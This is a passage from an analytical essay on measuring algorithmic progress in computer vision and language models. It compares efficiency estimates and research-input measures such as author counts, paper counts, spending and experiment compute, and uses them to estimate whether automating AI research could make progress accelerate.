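Sixteen months lies inside the interval, so chance could explain the whole gap. But Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons to expect their figure to be shorter.

They argue first that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Early networks could reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, which leaves little for better algorithms to save. They might never have reached a hard one at any budget, and then the measured saving is enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target can change the halving time by a factor of ten. Their own numbers show that nearly all of this happens at the top of the scale:

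| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The fitted equation explains the sudden drop. With AlexNet's 1.28 million images, σ(D) in 2012 was 0.856, so no amount of compute could have raised a 2012 network's accuracy above 86%. As the target approaches this ceiling, the compute a 2012 network would have needed goes to infinity, and so does the apparent efficiency gain of later networks. Far below the ceiling, the choice of target has little effect. At 60%, slightly easier than AlexNet's level, the model still gives a doubling time of 7.7 months. If the model is right, the easy target therefore can't explain why Hernandez and Brown got sixteen months, and their check at ResNet-50's level also suggests that it doesn't.

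The other reason Erdil and Besiroglu give is software. Faster routines for graphics chips shorten training, including when an old network is retrained with modern software. Hernandez and Brown deliberately exclude these gains by counting operations, which faster routines do not change. The gains can enter the nine-month figure wherever Erdil and Besiroglu calculated compute from training time, because at an assumed 30% of peak speed, a shorter training time implies less compute. It is unclear how many of the 124 estimates this affects. Retraining also helped AlexNet in a way that does affect the operation count. Hernandez and Brown believe their version started from better initial settings than the original, which would make the measured gain too small.

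The periods differ as well. Hernandez and Brown stop in May 2019, before researchers began to use Transformers, a design from language processing, for images. Erdil and Besiroglu include several of these networks. Their results show no sign of faster progress after 2019, which would have helped explain the gap. Algorithms account for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, and for 25% to 30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to the large networks that came later. Erdil and Besiroglu's exclusion of architecture search makes little difference either. Applying that rule to the Hernandez and Brown series would remove EfficientNet, and the series would then end with a 25-fold gain in mid-2018, at almost the same pace.

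A bigger difference between the studies is the amount of compute their networks use. In the retraining experiments, the networks use less and less, and EfficientNet matches AlexNet with a forty-fourth of its training compute. The published networks used more and more. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, the image Transformer ViT-Huge/14 took about 4 × 10^21 operations to train, some 8,500 times as many as AlexNet. If newer designs are only a little better at low compute but much better at high compute, the two studies should disagree in the direction they do.

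### Gains that appear only at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an improvement compute-dependent if it helps a lot with large amounts of training compute but helps little, or even hurts, with small amounts. At least one experiment hints that this happens in vision. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that Andrej Karpathy shrank an image Transformer until it used no more compute than a network from 1989, and it performed poorly.

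The detailed evidence comes from language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the design it displaced in language processing. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of performance and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the total gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, two changes whose benefit grows with scale. At 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

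If most gains are of this kind, measured efficiency can rise without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same type of Transformer every year on a growing budget. The model's efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM of equal performance, but it doesn't improve at all when compared with a slightly plainer Transformer.

Epoch AI's February 2026 review of software progress, an informal newsletter essay, points out that the LSTM experiments stop below 10^17 operations, so the results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach the budgets in question. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the benefit of extra compute changed between successive periods from late 2022 onwards and found no statistically significant shift. I think this is weak evidence against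 Gundlach and colleagues, because the estimated shifts were all positive, if imprecise, and the test starts years after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues themselves found that early and modern Transformers benefit from scale to nearly the same degree.

Few other data sets can settle whether efficiency gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts language models on a common scale of capability, had too few comparable models at different budgets to test this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore calls for efficiency estimates at several scales.

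The problem with the vision exponent is that Erdil and Besiroglu's model uses the same value of α_compute for every year. Suppose that a new design saves a factor of 2 at AlexNet's budget and a factor of 20 at a thousand times that budget. Hernandez and Brown would record a gain of about 2. In the published data, nearly all the networks with the new design would be large, so Erdil and Besiroglu's fit would attribute a gain closer to 20 to the passing of time. The nine-month figure may therefore include gains that appeared only because budgets grew, and dividing it by the growth in the number of authors treats all of them as a return to research. The Epoch AI review makes the same objection to estimates of r in general, concluding that they may greatly overstate the importance of research effort because no existing model counts growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

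Tadepalli takes from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments a growth rate of 0.09 a year for gains that do not depend on scale, compared with 0.92 for vision. At 0.09, efficiency would take almost eight years to double.

### Better data and better laboratories

Developers have also improved training data, which may account for much of what is counted as algorithmic progress in language models. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and the Epoch AI review largely agrees. One of its examples is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, but that 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

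Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim by experiment. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, newer text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, doubling it about every 18 months. Estimates from published language models are usually much higher, around threefold a year or more. Patel and Han caution that good data may matter less for large models and that their experiments were too small to show many of the gains from better recipes.

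Vision has an advantage in separating better algorithms from better data. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, so better data cannot have contributed to the 44-fold gain. Erdil and Besiroglu account for the number of training images but not their quality. Some of the later networks were trained on much larger collections than ImageNet, and if those images were also more useful, the estimate of algorithmic progress would include that benefit.

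Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes another problem with fits of this type, which is that they assume all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Some laboratories are ahead, and the quality of their algorithms affects how much compute and data they choose to use. If the better laboratories also run larger experiments, the fit attributes some of the effect of their methods to scale and underestimates the rate of progress. If good methods lead laboratories to use less compute and data, the fit overestimates it. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the quality of a laboratory's algorithms and the size of its data set produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

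Whitfill then compares an influential 2024 estimate for language models, by Anson Ho and colleagues, with controlled experiments. In the experiments, performance responded to extra data with an exponent of about 0.37, whereas the fit to published models gave 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons. The factor of nine applies to the log growth rate, so correcting for it would shrink a threefold yearly gain to about 13% and divide any r calculated from it by nine.

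The vision fit has the same structure. If the true α_compute were twice the estimate and α_year stayed the same, the halving time would rise from 8.1 months to 16. Nobody seems to have measured α_compute for vision in a controlled experiment, so there is no equivalent of the 0.37. Retraining avoids the problem because the experimenter, rather than the laboratory, decides how long each network trains.

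The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal, even within one data set. According to the Epoch AI review, the main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a sixfold gain a year for language models, while ordinary regression gives a twentyfold gain. The second rate is 1.7 times the first in logarithms. Across studies, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

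### Which rate belongs in the exponent

The best argument for nine months is that it comes closer to measuring what vision researchers were trying to produce. They wanted higher accuracy, and very few were trying to match AlexNet with less compute. If the denominator counts everyone who published in the field, the numerator should include what they achieved at the accuracies and budgets they worked with. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that a measure with fixed performance misses any rise in the best attainable score. Hernandez and Brown largely agree. They believe that 44-fold understates progress, partly because developers tuned the newer networks for final accuracy rather than for passing AlexNet's level quickly, and partly because the count begins only once a capability exists. They suggest that the work that first makes a capability possible could be worth another factor of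 100 or more.

The sixteen-month figure is better measured than the nine-month one. Hernandez and Brown counted operations under known conditions, with the same pictures for every network, and growing budgets can't have inflated the result. The figure is also the more natural choice for estimating what research would achieve if compute stopped growing. But it is based on six record-holding networks and has no confidence interval, and the author count used with it should cover 2012 to 2019, not the whole decade.

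An exponent above 1 for vision therefore depends on counting progress that the retraining experiments did not detect. Some of that progress was surely real, since the large networks reached accuracies that AlexNet could not. Neither study was designed to measure how much of it researchers would have achieved without larger budgets.

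## The input series: authors, papers and spending

The number of vision authors doubles about every 13 months. That falls between the two doubling times for efficiency, so r is above 1 with the 9-month figure and below 1 with the 16-month figure. Faster measured growth in research input always lowers r, so r would be above 1 with both figures if input doubled more slowly than every 16 months, and below 1 with both if it doubled faster than every 9 months.

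Many errors in an input series don't affect r because the calculation uses only the series' growth rate. If half of all authors in every year contribute nothing, the count is twice as high as it should be, but it still doubles every 13 months. An error affects r only if its relative size changes over the period.

### Counting authors

Erdil and colleagues count authors using OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers that labels each paper by subject. For vision, they count everyone who published a paper labelled both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Each person counts once, regardless of how many such papers they published or where they appear in the author list.

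They also made counts for three other kinds of software, using one label for each. In reinforcement learning, programs learn by trial and error, and efficiency means needing fewer trials. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem whose constraints are all linear. The paper gives the efficiency doubling times and the growth-rate ratios, and multiplying the two gives the doubling time of the author count:

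| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Growth-rate ratio | Authors double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 18 months |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 9.5 years |

SAT solvers improved little more than a third as fast as vision networks, but their ratio of efficiency growth to author growth is nearly three times as high because so few new authors joined the field. Vision and linear programming have almost the same ratio, although efficiency and the number of authors both grew about eight times as fast in vision.

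Vision has the fastest-growing author count of the four, partly because Erdil and colleagues require two labels. In 2012 computer vision was an established field, but few people in it used deep learning. The count therefore starts from a low base, and it can grow in two ways: new people can enter vision research, or people already in it can switch to deep learning. In logarithms the two add up:

growth of the count = growth in vision authors + growth in the share who use deep learning

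Authors switching to deep learning can raise the count of deep learning vision authors even if the field doesn't grow. If a field had 10,000 vision authors in both 2012 and 2022, and the share using deep learning rose from 1% to 80%, the count would rise from 100 to 8,000, a log growth rate of 0.44 a year. The real count rose nearly 600-fold. If switching accounted for a factor of 80, the total number of vision authors rose only about sevenfold, or 0.20 a year.

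In an extreme case of switching, the number of papers related to covid-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson (2023) cites this growth in the *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might advance once it nears human ability. He took it as evidence that scientists can change fields quickly, but doubted that the newcomers added nearly as much as the existing experts.

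It is reasonable to count people who switch to neural networks as new researchers. The efficiency series compares deep networks with one another, and someone who spent 2012 designing edge detectors by hand did little to reduce the compute needed to train AlexNet. When that person took up neural networks, the effort going into them increased.

But growth from switching has to end, because the share of vision authors who use deep learning can't exceed 100%. After that, the count grows only as fast as vision research as a whole. If that rate is 0.20 a year and the exponent r is 1.45, efficiency growth should eventually slow to 1.45 × 0.20 = 0.29 a year, a doubling every 2.4 years. If efficiency still doubled every nine months long after the switch was complete, that would suggest that the two-label count had overstated the growth in research effort and that r was higher than 1.45.

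Counting authors also misses changes in how much the average author contributes. A field that grows several-hundredfold in a decade probably takes in many people who are less experienced or less committed than its founders. If the average author's contribution halved over the ten years, effective input grew by about 0.57 a year instead of 0.64, and r rises from 1.45 to about 1.6. The count also omits engineers at companies who improve networks without publishing. If their number grew faster than the number of authors, the count understates the growth of input, and the estimate of r is too high.

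Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the choice of input measure. Ideally, they would choose the measure that best explains variation in progress. At a minimum, a model that includes the measure should fit the data better than one in which research effort has no effect. They could run this test for computer chess because they had 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish, a leading chess program, and daily figures for the number of test games its developers' system completed. The link between testing and progress was statistically significant (p = 0.004). For vision they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, so they could not compare input measures, and their choice of labels is a judgement about which papers matter.

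### Counting papers

Ho and Whitfill use the same two OpenAlex labels for vision but count papers instead of people. They say earlier work did the same, although Erdil and colleagues counted authors. They argue that a paper count gives more weight to more productive researchers, who publish more. Their central estimate of r for vision is above 1, and their estimate for language models is higher. The uncertainty is large, and the estimates across vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie on both sides of 1.

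Papers and authors need not grow at the same rate. The number of papers multiplied by the average number of authors per paper equals the number of authors multiplied by the average number of papers each one signs. In growth rates, this means

growth of papers = growth of authors + growth of papers per author − growth of authors per paper

If teams get larger and nothing else changes, papers grow more slowly than authors, and r comes out higher. If each person signs more papers, r comes out lower. These changes are usually too slow to matter much in a field growing as fast as vision. If the average team grew from three people to four over ten years, the yearly growth rate would fall by 0.03 and r would rise from 1.45 to about 1.5. An increase from 1.5 to 2 papers per author over the same period would lower r to about 1.4. AI teams have grown, but researchers may also sign more papers than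 they used to, which would partly cancel the effect.

A more basic problem is that papers are a product of research. If problems get harder and each paper takes twice as much work, effort can double while the number of papers stays the same. If researchers split their results across more papers, the count rises with no added effort. Erdil and colleagues raise a similar objection to patents, which economists have used to measure both the input and the output of research. A change in patent law can alter the number of filings without any change in the amount of research. Changes in academic publishing customs can affect the number of papers in the same way.

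AI-written papers can make this problem much worse. If the number of researchers stayed constant while AI tools doubled their output in two years, the paper count would grow at a log rate of 0.35 a year even though human effort had not grown. A limit on submissions per person would distort the series in the opposite direction by holding down the output of the most prolific authors.

Counting authors partly avoids this problem, since someone who uses AI to write five papers instead of one still counts once. However, AI tools also help people publish who would otherwise have written nothing. When AI does real research, such as writing code or running experiments, that work is also research input, so counting only humans would understate the growth of input and make r too high. The vision estimate of 1.45 largely avoids these problems because its data end in 2022. Anyone who extends the series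 to the present will have to separate human effort, useful work by AI, and text that took little effort or thought.

### Dividing spending by wages

Economists often start with research spending. Bloom and colleagues divide it by researchers' wages to get an effective number of researchers. If spending rises by 8% in a year and wages rise by 3%, the effective number of researchers rises by about 5%. Without this adjustment, a pay rise would look like an increase in research effort.

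According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom and colleagues measure research input for the US economy by adding up government and private investment in intellectual property and dividing the total by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Both measures are approximations. College graduates in 1949 were very different workers from those in 2015, because far fewer people went to college. It is also unclear whether investment in intellectual property is the right measure of the research that raises national productivity.

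Research spending corrected only for inflation grows faster than the number of researchers it can pay for, because graduate salaries have tended to rise faster than prices. Davidson points this out when comparing growth in constant dollars with the figures from Bloom and colleagues. Using constant dollars adds real wage growth to input growth and therefore lowers r.

Correcting spending for wages can still overstate the growth of research input. When an industry is already spending heavily, an attempt to double its research may mostly raise the price of the people and equipment it needs. The calculation therefore has to use the wages of the people the industry actually hires. Suppose that spending on vision research grew by 0.50 a year, graduate wages by 0.03 and the pay of deep-learning specialists by 0.15. Dividing by graduate wages would give input growth of 0.47, while dividing by specialists'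 pay would give 0.35. With efficiency doubling every nine months, r would be 2.0 in the first case and 2.6 in the second. Even the right average wage can leave an error, because the last person hired may be less productive than the average researcher.

The larger obstacle for vision is that few budgets are available. Technology companies do not usually report what they spend on image recognition, and a single team may work on images, text and robots. Estimates for AI software as a whole are already very rough. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson multiplies DeepMind's budget of about $1 billion by 10 to 100 to guess that the world spends between $10 billion and $100 billion a year on the people who develop leading AI software. His summary article, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gives about $20 billion for research and development in AI software. A tenfold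 error in the spending level would not affect r if the error were the same every year, but growth cannot be calculated from a single year's total.

### Weighting authors by salary

The closest thing to a spending series for vision comes from Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, written before he worked on the nine-month efficiency estimate. Besiroglu estimated the number of authors from each country in three areas of machine learning and multiplied each estimate by the average salary of scientists in that country. The salaries are a rough measure of quality, assuming that better-paid scientists contribute more. Davidson then adjusted the totals for inflation. Between 2012 and 2020, the resulting input grew by 0.20 a year in vision, 0.36 in language processing and 0.42 in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items.

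At 0.20 a year, vision input doubles every three and a half years. Over the eight years it grew about fivefold, while a count that doubles every 13 months would have grown about 165-fold. Salaries cannot explain most of this difference, because if the two series covered the same people, the average salary per author would have to have fallen to a thirty-third of its starting level. The series must cover different groups, and the most likely explanation is that the group Besiroglu counted included many vision researchers who were not yet using deep learning in 2012.

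Davidson paired this series with the sixteen-month doubling time from Hernandez and Brown. He describes it as a figure for running a network, but Hernandez and Brown measured it for training. Even with this figure, the slower of the two efficiency estimates, r is 0.52 / 0.20 = 2.6, far above 1. With the author count from Erdil and colleagues, the same efficiency figure gives 0.82. Switching the input series changes r by a factor of about 3.2, whereas switching the efficiency figure from sixteen months to nine changes it by a factor of 1.8. Davidson mentions both sixteen months and a newer estimate of ten in his summary article, but the calculation in the report uses sixteen.

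Davidson thought that even the input growth figure of 0.20 a year was probably too high, because the growth rates in the dissertation seemed very fast. In the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, research input grew by 2% to 10% a year. Davidson also doubted that the number of authors tracks the number of full-time researchers. He found the quality adjustment unconvincing, since new researchers within each country are mostly young and probably earn less than the national average for scientists. His model also uses cumulative research, which grows more slowly than yearly research if the field was expanding more slowly before 2012.

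These corrections would all raise the ratio above 2.6 if they lower input growth as he expects. But he adopted a value of only 1.25 for AI software in general. He considered the efficiency data even less certain than the input data, because he wanted to know how quickly the compute needed for human-level AI was falling, and progress on a single image benchmark is only a distant proxy for that. At 1.25, input growth of 0.20 a year would make efficiency double every 2.8 years. His exponent is best understood as a cautious assumption about AI software, since the vision data he cites would give a much higher number.

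Besiroglu himself asked whether progress was getting harder. Using 93 benchmarks and inputs based on publications, he found that research productivity, or progress per unit of research input, was falling by 4% to 26% a year, depending on the area. These rates do not translate directly into r, because he measured progress by benchmark results, while r is about the compute needed for a fixed result.

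Productivity can fall because ideas get harder to find or because researchers duplicate work, effects that β and λ respectively describe in the Jones law of motion. In a steady state, efficiency grows at a constant rate while the number of researchers rises, so productivity falls at the same rate as input grows. Duplication accounts for a fraction 1 − λ of the fall, and harder ideas for a fraction λ. With input growth of 0.20 a year and λ at 0.6, duplication accounts for 0.08 of the yearly fall and harder ideas for 0.12. With λ at 1, harder ideas account for all of it. The growth-rate ratio is the same in both cases, so even a steep fall in productivity is compatible with an exponent above 1.

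### How widely to define the field

The choice between a narrow and a broad count arises in every field. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues could have counted the people who work on the best chess engines or everyone who studies game-playing programs. They warn that the choice matters most when a field is new, because narrow counts start from a low base and can grow far faster than broad ones. The choice of measure can also matter in established fields. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique led by Alexey Guzey, which argued that the findings of Bloom and colleagues change under other reasonable measures of research effort, especially for computer chips.

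Estimates of research spending on chips vary widely with the definition used. Davidson uses about $80 billion a year for semiconductor research. Including all computing and electronics would raise the figure to about $400 billion, while counting only research aimed at AI chips might reduce it to a few billion. He suggests that the narrow definition is more relevant over short periods, when engineers adapt existing technology to AI, and the broad one over long periods, when progress depends on inventing new kinds of computer.

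By the same reasoning, the right growth rate for input to vision research over ten years probably lies between the 0.64 of the two-label count and the 0.20 of the salary-weighted series. Much of the progress came from people refining deep networks, whom the two-label count is meant to capture, but they relied on image datasets, benchmarks and mathematical methods that the wider field had built up.

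A slightly broader count of inputs would be enough to raise the sixteen-month estimate of r above 1. Input growth would have to fall from 0.64 to below 0.52 a year, and that difference of 0.12 compounds to a factor of 3.3 over a decade. Counting all vision authors would lower growth enough if the share using deep learning rose more than 3.3-fold in that time. Even if the share was just 50% in 2022, it would need to have been below 15% in 2012, when AlexNet had only just drawn attention to the method. A broad count would therefore very likely put r above 1 with either efficiency figure.

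The sixteen-month figure covers 2012 to 2019, and a field that starts from a low base usually grows fastest in its first years. If the two-label count grew faster up to 2019 than over the whole decade, the narrow estimate for that period is lower than 0.82, and a broader count would have to raise it by more for r to reach 1.

### Research from neighbouring fields

Even a perfect count of vision researchers would leave out people in other fields whose ideas improved vision networks. The Transformer, for example, came to vision from language processing. Vision research has also helped other fields. Ho and Whitfill point out that it heavily inspired the Transformer's residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Economists call such benefits spillovers.

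Spillovers can make it impossible to construct an input series. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the price of artificial light, which has a good record of progress. They gave up because that price depended on research into electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things, and they did not know how to add it all together. They published only the cases where they felt most confident that the research they counted matched the progress they measured.

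Leaving out a neighbouring field biases r only if that field's input grew at a different rate from vision's. The estimate is too high if the neighbour grew faster and too low if it grew more slowly. Suppose a quarter of the research behind vision progress came from language processing, and total input growth is a weighted average of the two fields' growth rates. In the salary-weighted series, language grew faster than vision, so including it raises input growth from 0.20 to 0.24 a year. With the sixteen-month doubling time, r then falls from 2.6 to about 2.2. In the two-label count, vision grew by 0.64 a year. Including a neighbour that grew by 0.36 lowers the average to 0.57 and raises r from 0.82 to about 0.9.

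For language models, Ho and Whitfill think that leaving out academic research probably makes r too low. Their second measure of input covers only the staff and computing power of OpenAI, whose workforce grew by about 0.85 a year between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI also draws on academic research, where both staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so adding academia would lower the growth of input and raise r. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because there is no good record of how much computing power academics have used, and many of the papers one would add have nothing to do with language models.

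Ho and Whitfill also give a reason to exclude most research done outside the leading companies. Its methods may be much less useful to those companies, because nobody knows in advance whether a method that works on a small network will work on a very large one. This objection is weaker for vision in the years after AlexNet, when a university group could still train a competitive network. It becomes stronger towards the end of the period, when the most accurate networks needed thousands of times AlexNet's compute and far fewer people could test an idea at full scale than published one.

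## Counting experiment compute as research input

Between 2012 and 2022, the number of vision researchers grew, and so did their computing power. They used much of that power for experiments, such as training a network with a new kind of layer to see whether its accuracy improves. If the extra experiments produced some of the efficiency gains, dividing efficiency growth by the growth in authors attributes those gains to people alone, and the estimated exponent is too high. Larger training budgets may also have inflated the efficiency series, but that is a separate problem, because an author count leaves out compute even when efficiency is measured correctly.

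### A formula with two inputs

Ho and Whitfill replace the single research input I with a function F(L, K) of labour, L, and experiment compute, K. The compute share, ε, is the percentage by which F rises when K rises by 1% and labour stays the same. If doubling both inputs doubles F, a 1% rise in labour raises F by (1 − ε)%. Total input then grows at a weighted average of the two rates:

g_I = ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L

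The assumption about doubling is harmless. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out, F is an index without natural units, so any departure from it ends up in λ. In a steady state β g_A = λ g_I, as before, and therefore

λ/β = g_A / (ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L)

Setting ε to zero gives back the headcount ratio. If compute has grown faster than labour, any positive ε lowers the estimate.

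Ho and Whitfill apply the formula to language models, using figures for OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 onwards. They put annual growth at 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for training efficiency, and ε at 0.67. Total input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, so λ/β is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. Counting only staff as input would have given 1.1 / 0.85 = 1.29.

The compute figure comes from OpenAI's annual spending on compute. If it tracks dollars, it understates the growth in computation, because each dollar buys more operations every year. If the price of computation fell by 0.3 log units a year, g_K would rise to 1.6 and the ratio would fall to 0.81.

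The choice of weights does not affect the result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which assumes that labour, experiment compute and training efficiency all grew about threefold a year. This makes the ratio 1 whatever ε is. The paper's full formula includes a third research input, the compute used to run AI systems as research assistants. That input was probably small until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months, so estimates for recent years will have to include it.

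### Where the compute share comes from

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff, include pay in shares and use a broader definition of research and development. Their figure of 0.67 is the average of these two estimates.

To treat a budget share as an elasticity, they assume competitive markets, in which a company buys compute and labour until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. On the first set of figures, 1% more compute costs $10 million and 1% more labour costs $7 million. If every extra dollar is equally useful, the gains from these two purchases are in the ratio 10 to 7. The gains must add up to 1%, since raising both inputs by 1% raises F by 1%. They are therefore 0.59% for compute and 0.41% for labour, the same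 as the budget shares.

Real companies may be far from this balance. A laboratory that doubles its staff every year uses managers' time on new hires in addition to paying their salaries, and it may buy chips before it needs them or receive them as part of an investment deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that the shares are still informative because they reflect what the company believes each input is worth. Few budgets are available for comparison. Epoch AI has compiled spending at three AI companies, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

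The non-labour share is much lower in other kinds of research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses US data in which labour accounts for around 70% of research and development spending, which would leave about 0.3 for everything else.

Surveys could be used to estimate ε without budget data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If they answered that doubling compute would speed up progress 1.3-fold and doubling both inputs would speed it up 1.6-fold, ε would be ln 1.3 / ln 1.6, or about 0.56. λ cancels in this ratio because it multiplies both logarithms.

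The choice of ε has little effect on the language-model estimate of λ/β, because OpenAI's staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. Raising ε from 59% to 75% only lowers the ratio from 0.99 to 0.93. The choice has a much larger effect once compute stops growing.

### When compute stops growing

If AI systems take over research while the number of chips stays fixed, labour can multiply but experiment compute cannot. The standard way to model this is the Cobb–Douglas form, F = K^ε L^(1−ε), in which ε stays constant however much the inputs change. Automated labour is again cA, though c now covers only the chips that run AI researchers. The law of motion becomes

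(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ K^(ελ) c^((1−ε)λ) A^((1−ε)λ − β)

With K and c fixed, progress accelerates only if the labour-only exponent, (1 − ε)λ/β, is greater than 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also separates labour from other research inputs, pointing out in a note that Bloom and colleagues count research dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, and that the exponent for labour alone is lower.

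With ε at two thirds, the correction divides every estimate of λ/β by three. OpenAI's 0.96 falls to 0.32, or to between 0.23 and 0.40 across the range of budget shares. Ho and Whitfill's estimates from paper counts, which Tadepalli lists as 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models, fall to 0.42 and 0.63. Only the upper end of the interval for language models stays above 1, falling from 3.21 to 1.07. Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller reduction for compute in their forecast.

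The two steps combine into one expression:

(1 − ε)λ/β = g_A / (g_L + (ε / (1 − ε)) g_K)

At an ε of two thirds, the fraction in front of g_K is 2, so growth in compute counts twice as much as growth in labour. Including OpenAI's compute growth in the formula would lower Tadepalli's headcount-based estimate from 1.07 to 0.92 / (0.86 + 2.6) = 0.27. He deliberately leaves out experiment compute and says his model cannot show whether a shortage of it would prevent an acceleration.

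In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) objects that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs then grow with A, and the factor of 1 − ε disappears.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, though, this cannot move the result across 1. If better algorithms make experiments cheaper, they did so in the past as well, so the number of experiments grew at g_K + g_A. For OpenAI the exponent is then 1.1 / (0.67 × 2.4 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.58. That is higher than 0.32 but still below 1, and the two versions always agree on this, because the condition

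g_A > ε(g_K + g_A) + (1 − ε) g_L

turns into (1 − ε) g_A > ε g_K + (1 − ε) g_L when one subtracts ε g_A from both sides. Cheaper experiments help after automation, but they also account for part of the progress that researchers made before it.

### The correction applied to vision

How far the vision exponent falls depends on what the publication count measures. If the count represents all research input, because a field with more computing power also publishes more, the exponent only needs to be multiplied by 1 − ε. With an ε of two thirds, the exponent falls from 1.45 to 0.48, and the estimate based on the sixteen-month doubling time falls from 0.82 to 0.27.

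That reading suits papers better than authors. If authors stand for labour alone, the calculation also needs the growth rate of experiment compute. As an illustration, suppose that compute grew twice as fast as the number of authors, at 1.28 a year. Then

λ/β = 0.924 / (0.67 × 1.28 + 0.33 × 0.64) ≈ 0.87

and the labour-only exponent is about 0.29. In this example the vision estimate is below 1 even before the correction for fixed compute.

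Nobody seems to have published a growth rate for the compute spent on vision experiments, but rough comparisons suggest that "twice as fast" is reasonable. In a comment on Davidson's essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while frontier labour grew by three or perhaps four. These informal estimates, which cover all of AI, imply growth rates of 1.42 a year for compute and 0.53 to 0.71 for labour. The labour range happens to include the 0.64 growth rate of the vision author count.

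Within vision, training compute rose 8,500-fold from AlexNet to ViT-Huge/14 in about eight years, a growth rate of 1.13 a year. With that figure the labour-only exponent is 0.32, and with Greenblatt's it is 0.27. However, two networks are a poor measure of a whole field's experiments. The field's total compute may have grown faster than the compute used to train its largest networks, since many more people were running experiments by the end.

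The value of ε is the weaker assumption. Two thirds fits a company that spent a billion dollars on research compute in 2024. The university groups that could still compete in vision in 2012 probably spent most of their money on people. If ε is 0.3, which is typical of US research, the nine-month estimate falls from 1.45 to 1.02 when the publication count measures all input, and to 0.78 when the number of authors measures labour and compute grew twice as fast. The estimate stays above 1 only if ε is below 0.31 in the first case and below 0.18 in the second.

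The correction for fixed compute depends on ε in the laboratory that automates its research, so a low share in the past would not determine what happens after automation. If that laboratory resembles OpenAI in 2024, its share is well above 0.31. If ε rose from 0.3 to 0.67 as the field grew, the Cobb–Douglas form describes the period badly, because it keeps ε constant.

### Experiments near the frontier

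A different reply to the compute correction concerns experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These may be the useful ones, because results from small networks may not carry over to large ones. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow, which he takes as evidence that the number of these experiments was not limiting it.

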